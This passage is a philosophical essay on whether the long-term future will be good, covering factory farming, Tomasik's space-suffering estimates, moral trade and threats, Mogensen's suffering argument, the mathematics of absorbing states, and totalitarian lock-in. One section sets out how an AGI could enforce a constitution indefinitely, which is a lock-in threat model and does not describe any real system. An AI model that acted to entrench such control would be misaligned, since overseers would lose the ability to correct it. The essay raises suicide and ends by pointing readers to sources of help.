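Farmed animals offer a test of claim (d) that does not depend on forecasts. Humans control these animals' lives almost completely, and over the past century humans have become far richer and more technologically advanced. If power and technology usually benefited those who live under them, the animals' lives should have improved.

Factory farming did not exist in 1900. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), people were slaughtering over 70 billion land animals in factory farms by 2025, and they kill about 200 million chickens every day. That is about 73 billion chickens a year, or nearly nine per living person. A chicken raised for meat usually lives about six weeks, so roughly 8 billion are alive at any time, or about one per person, not counting hens kept for eggs.

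Technology made this possible, and in some ways it made the animals' lives worse. Ben West's *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* (2017) explains that farmers once had to let chickens outside part of the time because they would otherwise lack vitamin D. After scientists learned to synthesise vitamins, farmers could keep the birds indoors for life. Antibiotics let farmers pack them close together, and West gives the average chicken's space as 67 square inches, less than a sheet of paper.

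Whether this outweighs human progress depends on how much chickens can suffer. If there is one chicken for each person, and an average human day is worth +10, then an average chicken's day has to be worse than −10 for the total to be negative. Someone who thinks chickens feel much less than people could therefore believe that the world has improved overall. But the chickens have not shared in the improvement, so claim (d) is false for the largest group of land animals that people breed.

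One explanation is that chickens can't protest. Forethought points out that much moral progress happened because mistreated people organised, went on strike and persuaded others. Animals and people who do not yet exist cannot do this. Designers could also create digital minds that never complain, whatever their lives are like. If progress depends on victims speaking for themselves, we should not expect it to reach these groups unless others act for them.

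### Whether efficiency removes suffering

West used to think that factory farming made a bad future likely, until a friend changed his mind. The friend argued that people are mostly lazy rather than cruel. They cause suffering when it is the easiest way to get something they want, and the most efficient methods do not seem to require it. Meat grown without an animal may become cheaper than meat from a chicken, just as trucks became more useful than mules. People will also give up a little to avoid cruelty, and technology will reduce how much they have to give up. So suffering should decrease as methods improve.

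The argument assumes that most people care slightly about others and hardly anyone wants them to suffer. For example, some shoppers pay extra for chocolate made without slave labour, but West knows of no large group that pays extra for chocolate made with it. If so, cheap ways to avoid suffering should be popular. This is a good reason to doubt that factory farming will last forever.

It is a weaker reason to expect less suffering in general. A later critic pointed out that machines replaced slaves and mules because their bodies were slow and tired easily, not because they suffered, so the history doesn't show that suffering is inefficient. West replied with the example of Quicksort, a fast algorithm for sorting a list, which presumably involves no suffering. An algorithm that also suffered would probably be slower, because the suffering would take extra work. But sorting a list is very different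 from keeping an animal or a robot out of danger, where pain may be useful. Before this exchange, West had written that he had become more worried that suffering might be useful, and had suggested that an agent might pursue its goal most efficiently if it felt really sad about falling short.

Some commenters on West's post doubted that laziness explains factory farming. Farmers worked hard to rebuild their chicken houses to give each bird less room, so greed may be a better explanation. Others noted that the first people to develop cultured meat did so out of concern for animals, which suggests that moral change can come before the technology. One commenter objected that less suffering does not by itself make the future good. West answered that he had assumed steady improvement would eventually make it good, but that improvement might instead level off while things were still bad overall.

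Anthis (2018), in *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk*, accepts that efficiency will probably end the farming of biological animals, but is less optimistic about other ways powerful minds might use weak ones. People enjoy having power over beings that can feel, and seem to find it more satisfying than power over a barren landscape. A robot cannot replace a victim whose feelings are part of what the powerful person wants. Anthis suggests that future people might keep sentient beings for war games, experiments or labour, and that punishment might motivate workers better than reward. A commenter on West's post suggests that the cheapest way to make a realistic game might be to fill it with conscious characters.

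These examples show that suffering could remain useful, but not how much there would be. West answered a similar argument by saying that most computation would have to involve suffering for the future to be bad overall. That requirement is too strong, because the total would still be negative if a tenth of all computation produced agony and the rest produced nothing.

In *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, Anthis (2022) lists arguments on both sides, scores each for the strength of its evidence, and adds up the scores in several different ways. Roughly three in ten of the totals come out highly negative, four in ten slightly negative and three in ten slightly positive, and hardly any come out highly positive. These proportions describe how his results vary with the method, not the probability that the future will be good or bad, and he recommends treating them with strong skepticism.

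Some people answer that humanity should survive and keep its options open, since later generations can stop expanding if they find they are doing harm. Anthis considers this circular, because those options are valuable only if later generations use them well, and whether they will is the point in dispute. People who give this answer are in effect assuming that whoever controls chickens in 2300 will care more about them than people do now.

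### Tomasik on settling space

The writer Brian Tomasik thinks expansion into space would probably increase suffering even if humane people led it. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) gives about a 70% probability that colonising space would cause more suffering than it prevented. He deliberately leaves happiness out of this estimate, so it is compatible with a future with far more happiness than suffering.

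Much of Tomasik's pessimism comes from the number of minds that could exist. If settlers cut the suffering in the average life to a thousandth of its former level, but there were a million times as many lives, total suffering would be a thousand times greater. He notes that life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, so a civilisation that captured more could run vastly more minds. Total suffering would rise unless those minds hardly suffered at all.

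Tomasik describes several ways it could happen without anyone being cruel. People might spread wild animals to other planets because they admire nature and don't think about how many young animals die soon after birth. Scientists might simulate evolution in enough detail for the simulated animals to feel pain. An AI system might contain *suffering subroutines*, small programs that learn somewhat as animals learn from pain, and its owners might run enormous numbers of them for profit. But nobody knows whether such programs could feel anything, and Tomasik's estimate is a judgement about many such uncertainties.

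Colonists could also relieve suffering. David Pearce has suggested "cosmic rescue missions" to help wild animals on other planets. Tomasik replies that no one has found such animals, while we know that animals from Earth can suffer. He adds that environmentalists might oppose interfering with alien habitats.

Settlement could reduce suffering if aliens would otherwise use the same space more cruelly. Tomasik supposes that aliens would cause 1 unit of suffering and compassionate humans only 0.5, but that there is an even chance that compassionate humans lose control to forces as bad as the aliens. Settlement from Earth then causes an expected 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 units. It reduces suffering only if the probability that aliens would otherwise come is above 75%, which he finds hard to believe.

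Tomasik thinks that trying to stop the settlers would probably fail, and that both sides would do better to compromise. People who want to settle space could agree not to spread wild animals or create computer programs that suffer, and in return those who fear suffering could stop opposing them. Each side would get most of what it wants, but only if the settlers kept their promises after they no longer needed anyone's support.

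### Whether people will converge on the good

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that few futures come close to the best one. Forethought argues that people may still reach one of these futures, because they sometimes hit small targets by aiming at them. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers wanted to build them.

The most direct route to a good future is for nearly everyone to aim at the right thing. Most people with power must form an accurate view of what makes a future good and want to act on it. They must want to do good whatever it turns out to be. Someone who wants to help the poor, and would keep doing the same things even if she learned that something else was better, does not meet this condition. Even then, people could fail by going extinct, having false beliefs about how the world works, or letting competition decide the outcome. But if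 all the conditions held, even a world dictator might produce an excellent future, because he would discover what was good and want to bring it about.

One reason to expect those in control to make the future good for others is that people already agree about a great deal, such as the value of health and wealth. Forethought answers that these are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree about them without agreeing about what they are for. With better technology, small differences in what people value could lead them to want very different futures. A hedonist might want minds in constant bliss, while someone who cares about satisfying desires might think that those minds had almost no desires left to satisfy.

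Past moral progress is also weak evidence that those in control will make the future good for others. People today approve of past changes in values partly because they grew up with the results. Liberal values may also have spread because they helped industrial economies grow, and that advantage could disappear once machines did all the work.

Superintelligent machines' advice would correct many factual mistakes, but people could ignore the moral advice. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook. Similarly, a man might buy his wife a birthday present even though he suspects that after a million years of reflection he would give the money to strangers instead. His choice seems reasonable, which suggests that people may have good reasons not to defer to what they would think after endless reflection.

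Wealth might also make people more generous, because someone who already has everything she wants for herself loses little by helping others. Even if she only weakly wishes to do good, she could spend most of a vast fortune on it. But billionaires do not yet behave this way. Forethought puts their total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Future technology might also offer more expensive ways to be selfish, such as making thousands of happy copies of oneself or collecting galaxies. Forethought similarly replies to Christiano that patient people may come to own most of the wealth but want it for themselves or for a mistaken ideology, and that the most important decisions may come before they have had time to get rich.

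Forethought's main argument applies whether or not there are moral facts. If there are, the truth about morality would probably strike most people as strange, and they might learn it without wanting to act on it. If there aren't, people who start from different attitudes have no reason to reach exactly the same views. Even two hedonists could disagree about which experiences are best. A small disagreement like this would ruin the result, because on these views each of them thinks the other's ideal future wastes nearly all the value that was possible. This last step assumes that very few possible futures are nearly as good as the best one. If many are, people can disagree about the details and still do well.

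### What trade could achieve, and how threats spoil it

People who disagree can still trade. Suppose most people want a comfortable society in the Milky Way, and a few total utilitarians want as much happiness as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way and let the utilitarians have every other reachable galaxy. Both groups would get nearly everything they want, because one galaxy is enough for the majority. Forethought considers trade a more realistic route to an excellent future than universal agreement.

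Trade can also help when both sides want the same resources. If one group cares about bliss and another about wisdom, they can create people who are blissful and wise. This does not always work. If Annie and Bob both think worship is supremely important but worship different gods, neither gains from a temple to the other's god. Each could make a better deal with Claudia, who mostly cares about forests. Groups that want as much as possible of one precise thing may have the least to offer each other.

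How well altruists do would then depend on how much they own before they start trading. Forethought roughly guesses that if one person in a thousand has the right altruistic values, such people may make up about 1% of those whose desires never level off. People whose desires do level off are easily satisfied and will sell what they do not need, but the altruists have to share it with others who always want more, such as people who collect galaxies or build monuments.

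Those who have nothing to sell can benefit from trade only if someone buys on their behalf. A chicken can't pay a farmer to treat it better, but a person who cares about chickens can. The same would be true of digital minds whose owners did not care about them. If it cost little to treat them well, a small minority who cared could protect a great many. This is the most hopeful part of the argument for claim (d), because it doesn't require most controllers to be kind. But power must be spread widely enough that some of those who care have a share of it, and the majority must not forbid what the minority wants to buy.

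Threats could undo these gains. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob hands over his resources. If he gives in, he loses resources he would have used to do good, and if he refuses, the animals may suffer. Either way, he would prefer that Alice did not exist. Altruists are especially vulnerable to threats because they care about many possible victims and may be unwilling to make threats themselves.

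Carrying out even a few threats could cancel most of the good that trade produced. If 1% of all resources went into carrying out threats, and each unit did 99 times as much harm as a unit spent well did good, the harm would cancel all the good done by spending the other 99% well (99 × 1 − 1 × 99 = 0). Forethought does not estimate how common such threats would be. Anthis notes that a threat can work without being carried out, and that people can discourage threats by committing in advance never to give in. But such a commitment protects the animals only if Alice believes it.

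### If most people look after themselves

Adam Smith observed that the butcher and the baker provide our dinner out of self-interest, not benevolence. The world has become much richer although few people have tried to enrich it. So perhaps the future can be good without anyone aiming to make it good.

Forethought accepts that selfish people with advanced technology could make their own lives far better than ours. They could do well for everyone only if what was good for each of them matched what was good overall. That might happen if only good experiences had value, and having them led people to recognise that value and seek more. But selfish people would still have no reason to create happy strangers. They might create servants instead, and would care how the servants felt only if it affected the service. Adam Smith's baker had to please his customers because they could go elsewhere, which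 a digital servant or a chicken can't do.

Selfish people might also fail to get the best lives for themselves. If only minds very unlike ours could have the most valuable experiences, a person might have to become someone else to have them, and self-interest would give her no reason to do that.

MacAskill had estimated that, if humanity survives, the future's expected value is under 1% of what it could be. After weighing such arguments, he raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%. As with the scores in *No Easy Eutopia*, a low percentage does not mean that people will have bad lives.

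### Whether happiness can outweigh extreme suffering

Suppose the controllers share the benefit and nearly everyone flourishes, but some people live in agony. A total utilitarian would still call this future good if it contained enough happiness. Many people accept this kind of trade-off within a single life, as when a woman endures a painful operation to gain twenty good years. It is harder to accept when the people in agony get none of the happiness.

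Anthis thinks that happiness and suffering have no natural units, so we can't measure how much of one makes up for a given amount of the other. When people ask themselves how many days of the greatest pleasure they would want in return for one day of the worst pain, the pain usually seems larger. This may be because human bodies can be injured in an instant but have no equally sudden source of joy. If so, engineers might one day design minds with pleasures as intense as our worst pains.

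Andreas Mogensen, in *The Weight of Suffering*, sets out an argument that some suffering is too deep for any amount of happiness to make up for it. We can state it with three groups of people. The first group lives in constant agony. The people in the second have lives that are only slightly bad, with perhaps a few more headaches than pleasures. Those in the third are happy. The argument then goes as follows:

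1. If the agony is deep enough, adding the first group to the world is worse than adding any number of slightly bad lives.
2. However many happy people we add, the world becomes worse if we also add enough slightly bad lives.
3. So take any number of happy people, and add enough slightly bad lives to make the whole addition bad.
4. Now replace the slightly bad lives with the lives of agony. By the first premise, this makes things worse still.
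5. Therefore adding the happy people and the people in agony together makes the world worse, however many happy people there are.

Each premise is plausible on its own. Few people would choose a lifetime of torture for a thousand others to spare a vast number of strangers a few headaches each. If we keep adding lives not worth living, it seems they must eventually outweigh any fixed amount of good. The fourth step also assumes, as most people would grant, that the presence of the happy people does not change which of the other groups is worse.

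Total utilitarians reject the first premise. If a life of agony is worth −10,000 and a slightly bad life is worth −0.01, then a little over a million slightly bad lives are worse than one life of agony. Someone who can't believe this could instead reject the second premise and hold that slight harms add up only to a limit. If the total for slightly bad lives could never be worse than −1,000, a happy population worth 2,000 would outweigh any number of them. This view is consistent, and the limit would also explain why the first premise seemed true. But it implies that one happy city could make up for creating any number of people who would each have been better off not existing.

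Accepting Mogensen's conclusion also has a drawback, because it implies that a galaxy of flourishing people would be worse than empty space if it also contained enough people in deep agony, even if they were a trillionth of the population. It is also unclear how deep the suffering must be. If we reduce the agony a little at a time, we eventually reach a life that is only slightly bad, and at some point happiness must become able to compensate for the suffering. Any exact point seems arbitrary, since two almost identical pains would fall on either side of it.

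The conclusion would also apply to the present. If some people or farmed animals already suffer that deeply, no increase in happiness elsewhere could make up for their lives, and those in control would have to prevent such suffering if they wanted a good world.

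## How a future could become not worth living, with no way out

Haldane hoped that people would end an injustice once it became intolerable. His hope is a version of claim (e), that someone can undo the mistakes, and it fails if a society can get into a bad condition that nobody can or will end. In mathematics, an *absorbing state* is one that a process can enter but never leave. Extinction is an absorbing state for a species. An absorbing state full of beings whose lives contain more bad than good could be worse than extinction.

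### How a small risk adds up

Suppose civilisation has a 0.01% chance of entering such a state in each century. Hardly anyone would plan their life around a risk of one in 10,000. But the chance that civilisation has entered the state within n centuries is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ.

If civilisation has a 0.01% chance each century of entering an inescapable state in which life isn't worth living, the chance over a million years, or 10,000 centuries, is 1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%. Over ten million years, the chance of avoiding that state is only about one in 22,000. Earth will probably remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and people who settled space could last far longer.

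The result depends on the risk staying above some fixed level. Suppose instead that the risk is 1% this century, a hundred times higher than before, but halves every century after that. The sum 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … never exceeds 2%, so the chance of ever entering the bad state is at most 2%, even in an endless future. The table also includes a slower decline, in which the risk in the nth century is 1% divided by n.

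| Time | 0.01% every century | 1%, halving every century | 1% divided by the number of the century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.1% | 1.98% | 2.9% |
| 100,000 years | 9.5% | 1.99% | 7.2% |
| 1 million years | 63% | 1.99% | 9.3% |
| 10 million years | 99.995% | 1.99% | 11.4% |

With the slower decline, the risks add up without limit, so a civilisation that lasted forever would be certain to enter the bad state. But the chance that it had already done so would reach 50% only after more than 10³¹ years, long after the last stars had burnt out, so this eventual certainty may have no practical importance.

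How the risk changes over time depends on its source. A risk that comes from something societies do repeatedly, such as handing power to new rulers, might stay roughly constant. A risk that comes from a single event, such as the invention of a technology that makes rebellion impossible, will be high for a while and then mostly disappear, because by then the society will have either avoided the trap or fallen into it. For a single event, the size of the risk when it happens therefore matters more than the next million years.

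Being unsure about the risk is also different from knowing that it is small. Suppose a woman is 90% confident that no society can stay bad forever. If she is wrong, she thinks the risk is 0.1% a century. Her average estimate for the coming century is 10% × 0.1% = 0.01%, as in the first example. But over a million years, her probability of permanent bad conditions rises to about 10%, not 63%, because if such conditions are impossible, they remain impossible however much time passes. Each century that passes safely also gives her slightly more reason to think they are impossible.

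### Good conditions that also last

A society might instead enter a condition that is permanently good, for example by setting up fair institutions that nobody could ever overthrow. Let b be the chance of entering a permanent bad condition in a given century, and g the chance of entering a permanent good one. The chance that something permanent happens in that century is b + g, and the bad outcome accounts for a fraction b/(b + g) of it. If b and g stay constant, this fraction is the same in every century, so the chance of ending badly is

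b / (b + g).

If b is 0.01% and g is 0.04%, the chance that the future is ruined is 0.01/0.05 = 20%, even though the same 0.01% risk earlier looked almost certain to ruin it. After a million years, the chance that neither outcome has happened is less than 1%.

The chance of ending badly depends only on the ratio between the two chances. If both were ten times higher, the future would be settled after an average of 20,000 years instead of 200,000, but the chance of ending badly would still be 20%. Slowing everything down equally therefore doesn't reduce that chance unless people use the extra time to improve the odds. Halving b alone would reduce it to about 11%.

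Extinction would add another way for the process to stop. If its chance were 0.05% a century, the chance of a permanent bad condition would fall to 10%, but the chance of a permanent good one would fall from 80% to 40%. Human extinction might not end the process, though. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill thinks that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation while Earth was still habitable. That species would face the same risks of getting stuck.

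A bad condition could take up most of the future without being permanent. Suppose that civilisation has a chance b per century of entering the condition and, once in it, a chance r per century of leaving, and that it can enter again later. If no good condition is permanent, civilisation spends b/(b + r) of its time in the bad condition in the long run. If b is 0.01% and bad periods last an average of 1,000 years, r is 10% and the share is about 0.1%. If they last an average of 100 million years, the share is 99%. The argument therefore requires a reason to think that bad conditions could last much longer than any state or empire has.

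### Dystopias that nobody, some or most people want

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) uses the term *unrecoverable dystopia* for a world in which civilisation survives but gets locked into a terrible form with little or no value. According to the EA Forum's *Dystopia*, he divides these worlds by who wants them. In an *undesired* dystopia, none of the people want that world. In an *enforced* dystopia, some of them want it and impose it on the rest, as the Party does in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In a *desired* dystopia, most of them want it.

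A dystopia in Ord's sense need not contain lives that are not worth living, because a world can have little value without containing anything bad. The forum's article gives Bostrom's society of unconscious machines, in which nobody has a life, as an example of a desired dystopia. It also notes that a classical utilitarian might count a world as a dystopia if everyone in it were permanently as well off as the most privileged people today, because the same resources could have produced far more happiness. Yet the people in that world would have good lives. So an unrecoverable dystopia may be much more probable than a permanent future that is bad for those who live in it.

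A desired dystopia could still be full of bad lives. Imagine a religion that teaches that pain purifies the soul. Its followers, including its leaders, live in chronic pain and would vote to keep things as they are. A hedonist would say their lives are not worth living. They might be doing well on a desire-satisfaction theory that counts every desire, since they want the pain. If only fully informed desires count, the answer depends on whether they would still want the pain after learning that it doesn't purify the soul. An objective-list theorist would have to weigh the pain and the false belief against their friendships and sense of community.

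Ord's division is also based on what *actors* want, and not everyone who can suffer is an actor. Chickens, for example, have no influence over the world they live in. A world could therefore be what most of its decision-makers want even though most lives in it are bad.

### Why past regimes ended

Enforced dystopias are the easiest to picture, because the twentieth century had several. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan says that totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians but needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power. He argues that they used most of it to try to turn people with ordinary selfish concerns into willing servants.

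The main totalitarian regimes did not last long. In extracts from the chapter published on Econlib (2005), Caplan notes that Hitler's Reich lasted less than thirteen years before it lost a war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. Caplan asks whether such regimes are short-lived by nature or whether the world has been lucky.

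Caplan thinks the answer depends on succession. A regime that wants to last needs new leaders who are as committed as the old ones. But as long as freer countries exist, a totalitarian state has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously far behind, and what those leaders see abroad weakens their faith. He concludes that the great dangers are any technology that helps solve the succession problem and any movement towards world government.

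North Korea, which the forum's article calls arguably a stable local dystopia, suggests that the problem can be solved even now. One family has ruled the country since 1948 and has passed power from father to son twice. But North Korea is much poorer than South Korea, as Caplan's dilemma would lead us to expect, and a country that weak could not rule the world.

On Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5% probability, which he admits involves guesswork, that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. That is about 0.5% a century, fifty times the risk in the first example. But a government that lasts a thousand years is not necessarily permanent. If such governments kept arising at that rate and lasted a thousand years on average, the world would spend about 5% of its time under them.

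Caplan also warns that a world government meant to protect people from other catastrophes could lead to a worse one, but Bostrom thinks only a singleton could control competition in the long run. Both could be right, because a world government might make an undesired dystopia less likely and an enforced dystopia more likely.

### How new technology could make a condition permanent

Assadi describes several technologies that could solve the succession problem, though he presents them as ways for humanity to choose its future. If medicine stopped ageing, leaders could hold office indefinitely. Artificial systems that did the important work of government could keep their goals unchanged by correcting errors in their stored data, and people could restore them to an earlier version if their goals drifted. A tyrant could use these technologies to preserve the future he wanted, just as other people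 could use them to preserve a good one.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examined this possibility in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means machines that can do almost all the work humans can. They call a feature of society locked in from a certain time if people could not have predicted its long-run outcome before then, but only a few outcomes remain likely afterwards. A locked-in society can still change within limits, such as through booms and busts. Its rulers may even be able to change it completely but never want to.

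Forethought summarises how a dominant world power could make a constitution last indefinitely:

1. It builds an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. It puts this AGI in charge, or designs all police and military machines to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building machines that don't.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
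4. It reloads the original from time to time, to check that later versions, which have learned and changed, still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. Reloading the original would prevent gradual drift, but it would not help if the constitution was badly written or if its founders never imagined the case. The machines might then apply a foolish rule forever. The plan also assumes that the builders can give an AGI exactly the goal they intend. If they fail, the result could be just as permanent but not what anyone wanted.

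Several of MacAskill's other examples concern death, which has so far ended the rule of every tyrant who was not overthrown. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training a close imitation of it, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. This regime might have been less stable than it sounds, since each copy would have had Stalin's ambition and his suspicion of everyone around him. A ruler could reduce that risk by copying more obedient assistants instead.

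Longer lives could also slow moral progress, even without a tyrant. MacAskill cites Max Planck's view that science usually advances because older scientists die and a new generation replaces them, and suggests that the same may be true of morality. If people stopped dying, or chose their children's moral beliefs for them, one generation's opinions could last indefinitely. Most people in 1800 would have passed on some opinions that people today find appalling, and there is no reason to think today's generation is the first to make no serious mistakes.

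Rulers wouldn't need all these technologies at the start. They might begin with a regime that is likely to survive for ten years, use those years to make it likely to survive for another twenty, and use those to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. It works only if the regime's yearly risk of losing power falls faster than its age grows. Suppose the risk is 10% in the first ten years, 5% in the next twenty, 2.5% in the next forty, and so on. The regime's total chance of ever losing power is only about 19%. But if the risk stays at 10% for each period while the periods keep doubling, the regime has an 83% chance of falling within 1.3 million years and will almost certainly fall in the end.

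### Reasons to doubt that anything lasts forever

If a small risk of disaster each century makes disaster likely over a million years, a small chance of escape each century makes escape likely too. If civilisation has a 0.01% chance each century of entering a dystopia and the same chance of leaving it, it will spend only half its time there in the long run. Anyone who thinks a dystopia would be permanent therefore has to explain why the chance of escape would shrink towards zero when the chance of entering one did not.

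MacAskill argues that a society can be open to many futures until somebody with the right technology closes off all but one. He compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably and then settles in one slot. But the ball settles because of friction, so he needs an equivalent in history. He suggests that the main causes of change could each disappear. Rulers may stop dying, inventors may run out of things to invent, better forecasts may prevent mistakes and disasters, and there may be no foreign rivals left. The list is plausible, but every one of these causes would have to disappear, because any that remained would give a dystopia some chance of ending.

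80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that a totalitarian regime would first have to dominate a substantial part of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government. Then it would have to eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. If it had a one-in-five chance at each of these four tasks, and the chances were independent, it would succeed about once in 600 attempts. In practice the chances would not be independent, since a regime that had conquered its rivals would find it easier to crush resistance at home.

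Conquest might not be necessary. *How to make the future better* suggests that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could outgrow all its rivals by seizing unclaimed resources in the solar system. It might gain about a billion times as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun. Humanity now uses about a ten-thousandth of that amount of sunlight energy reaching Earth, so a country that started with a tenth of humanity's energy would have to increase its use about 10¹⁴ times, which takes 47 doublings. If its industry doubled every year, it could reach that level in less than fifty years, within one ruler's lifetime.

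Distance is a better reason for doubt. A ruler on Earth cannot supervise the most distant galaxies our descendants might settle, so a mistake made here need not spread everywhere. But distance also protects bad regimes. If Shulman is right that settled star systems are hard to attack, a cruel government with its own settled share of space would be as safe as his Eudaimonians. MacAskill notes that if defenders have a lasting advantage, whoever first receives the star systems could keep them indefinitely. He adds that launching small, fast probes to every star in the galaxy, and to the galaxies beyond it, might take only minutes or hours of the Sun's energy. People could therefore decide who controls these systems long before they understood the consequences.

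Nothing in history has lasted long enough to test these claims. In 1787 John Adams predicted that America's new institutions would not wholly wear out for thousands of years, and so far they have lasted about 240. Even MacAskill, a leading defender of the idea of lock-in, thinks events this century will remove only about a third of the uncertainty about how valuable the future will be, as measured by statistical variance.

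### Why controllers might keep a world that is bad for them

Rulers can flourish while their subjects suffer, so a world could stay bad for everyone else even if the people in control would not put up with being miserable themselves. MacAskill suspects that people who become world dictators are more likely than average to be sadists, who might keep others suffering because they enjoy it. A world can also be bad for its rulers and still continue. Hiero, for example, said that ruling made him wretched and that he could not stop.

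Sometimes nobody is in control. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagines a society with two rules. Everyone must spend eight hours a day giving themselves strong electric shocks, and if anyone breaks either rule, everyone else must unite to kill that person. Every citizen hates these rules but obeys them because the others would kill anyone who didn't. No ruler benefits from the arrangement or has the power to end it.

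His society would be easier to escape than it looks. Suppose it has 1,000 citizens, and a majority can always overpower a minority. If one person refuses to follow the rules, the other 999 kill her, but if 501 refuse on the same morning, they can end the rules. Each of them only needs to be confident that the others will refuse too, and real governments have collapsed within weeks once people saw how many of their neighbours were protesting. The example shows that a society can be stuck in a condition nobody wants, but not that it would stay stuck for a million years.

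Competition between groups is harder to end, because a group that stops competing first may be destroyed by one that carries on. Assadi explains how the results of this competition could become permanent. The industrial revolution transformed the farming societies that earlier competition had produced. If technology eventually stops advancing, no further revolution will come, and the practices that prevail at that point could last forever. Everyone with any power might regret them and still have no safe way to give them up.

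Rulers can also be sincerely wrong about what is good for them. The leaders of the religion of pain suffer along with everyone else and would regard relief as a temptation. In the past, their grandchildren would probably have had doubts. MacAskill worries that a zealot could use technology to make himself so certain that no evidence could change his mind. Moderate people might do the same under social pressure, to prove that they could never be tempted by a view their community finds repulsive. If such people also lived forever and held power, they could keep a mistake going without being dishonest or cruel.

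The people who created a bad system might come to hate it and find that their machines would not let them change it. Suppose a society determined to abolish death orders its machines to keep every mind running and to stop anyone who tries to change the order. Thousands of years later, the oldest minds develop a constant, incurable distress that nobody foresaw. Those who gave the order may be among the victims, but the machines keep obeying it. The founders could have avoided this by including a way to amend the order, but the same process could also be used to remove good rules. MacAskill points out that people who fear fascists might one day take power have a reason to make their own values hard to change.

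Finally, rulers might alter people's minds, including their own, so that nobody objects. MacAskill thinks that people in a future dictatorship would probably support their leader because someone had designed them to. The government would not need to watch or punish citizens who were certain never to rebel, so it could achieve without violence what Caplan says the twentieth-century regimes were trying to achieve. A ruler who was sometimes tempted to resign could remove that temptation from her own mind.

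How bad this would be depends on what else the designers changed. If they made people happy as well as obedient, a hedonist would find nothing wrong with those people's lives. But an employer who found that fear made digital workers more productive could leave the fear in place and remove only the wish to complain. Nobody inside the system would have a motive to fix it, so this may be the most durable kind of bad future.

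### The claim that people can always leave

If people can always choose to die, that might seem to limit how bad any future could be. The Stoic Epictetus told his students that the door is open, and that people who choose to stay in life, like children who choose to stay in a game, should not complain about it. In an essay on suicide published posthumously in 1777, David Hume argued that people's natural horror of death is so strong that nobody has ever given up a life worth keeping. Someone might infer that nobody has to endure a life not worth living, and therefore that any life that continues must be worth living.

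Even if Hume was right about people who die by suicide, it doesn't follow that everyone who goes on living has a good life. He was also wrong about them, because despair distorts people's judgement. Someone in a crisis may feel certain that nothing can improve when a great deal can. Most people who survive a suicidal crisis do not later die by suicide, and many go on to have lives they are glad of.

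Leaving is also not always possible. An infant or a chicken cannot form the intention to leave, and a digital mind might have no control over whether its program runs. Other beings could form the intention, but someone might stop them from acting on it. Rulers who wanted workers or victims would have an obvious reason to do this, and machines ordered to keep every mind running would do it without malice.

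People also stay alive for reasons that have nothing to do with their own good. A father may stay alive for his children, and a political prisoner may do so to testify one day about what happened to her. Others stay alive out of religious duty. Epictetus himself told students who longed to be free of their bodies to wait for God to release them. So if people in some future society carried on living, that would be very weak evidence that their lives were good for them, and the old claim guarantees nothing about the future.

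None of this gives anyone a reason to end a life. The arguments about absorbing states concern what might happen to whole civilisations over very long periods, not the prospects of any particular person. Nobody alive today can know that a bad future is coming, let alone that it would be permanent. Someone who feels that her life is not worth living is very unlikely to be in a condition that can never change, and a doctor, a crisis line or a person she trusts can help.
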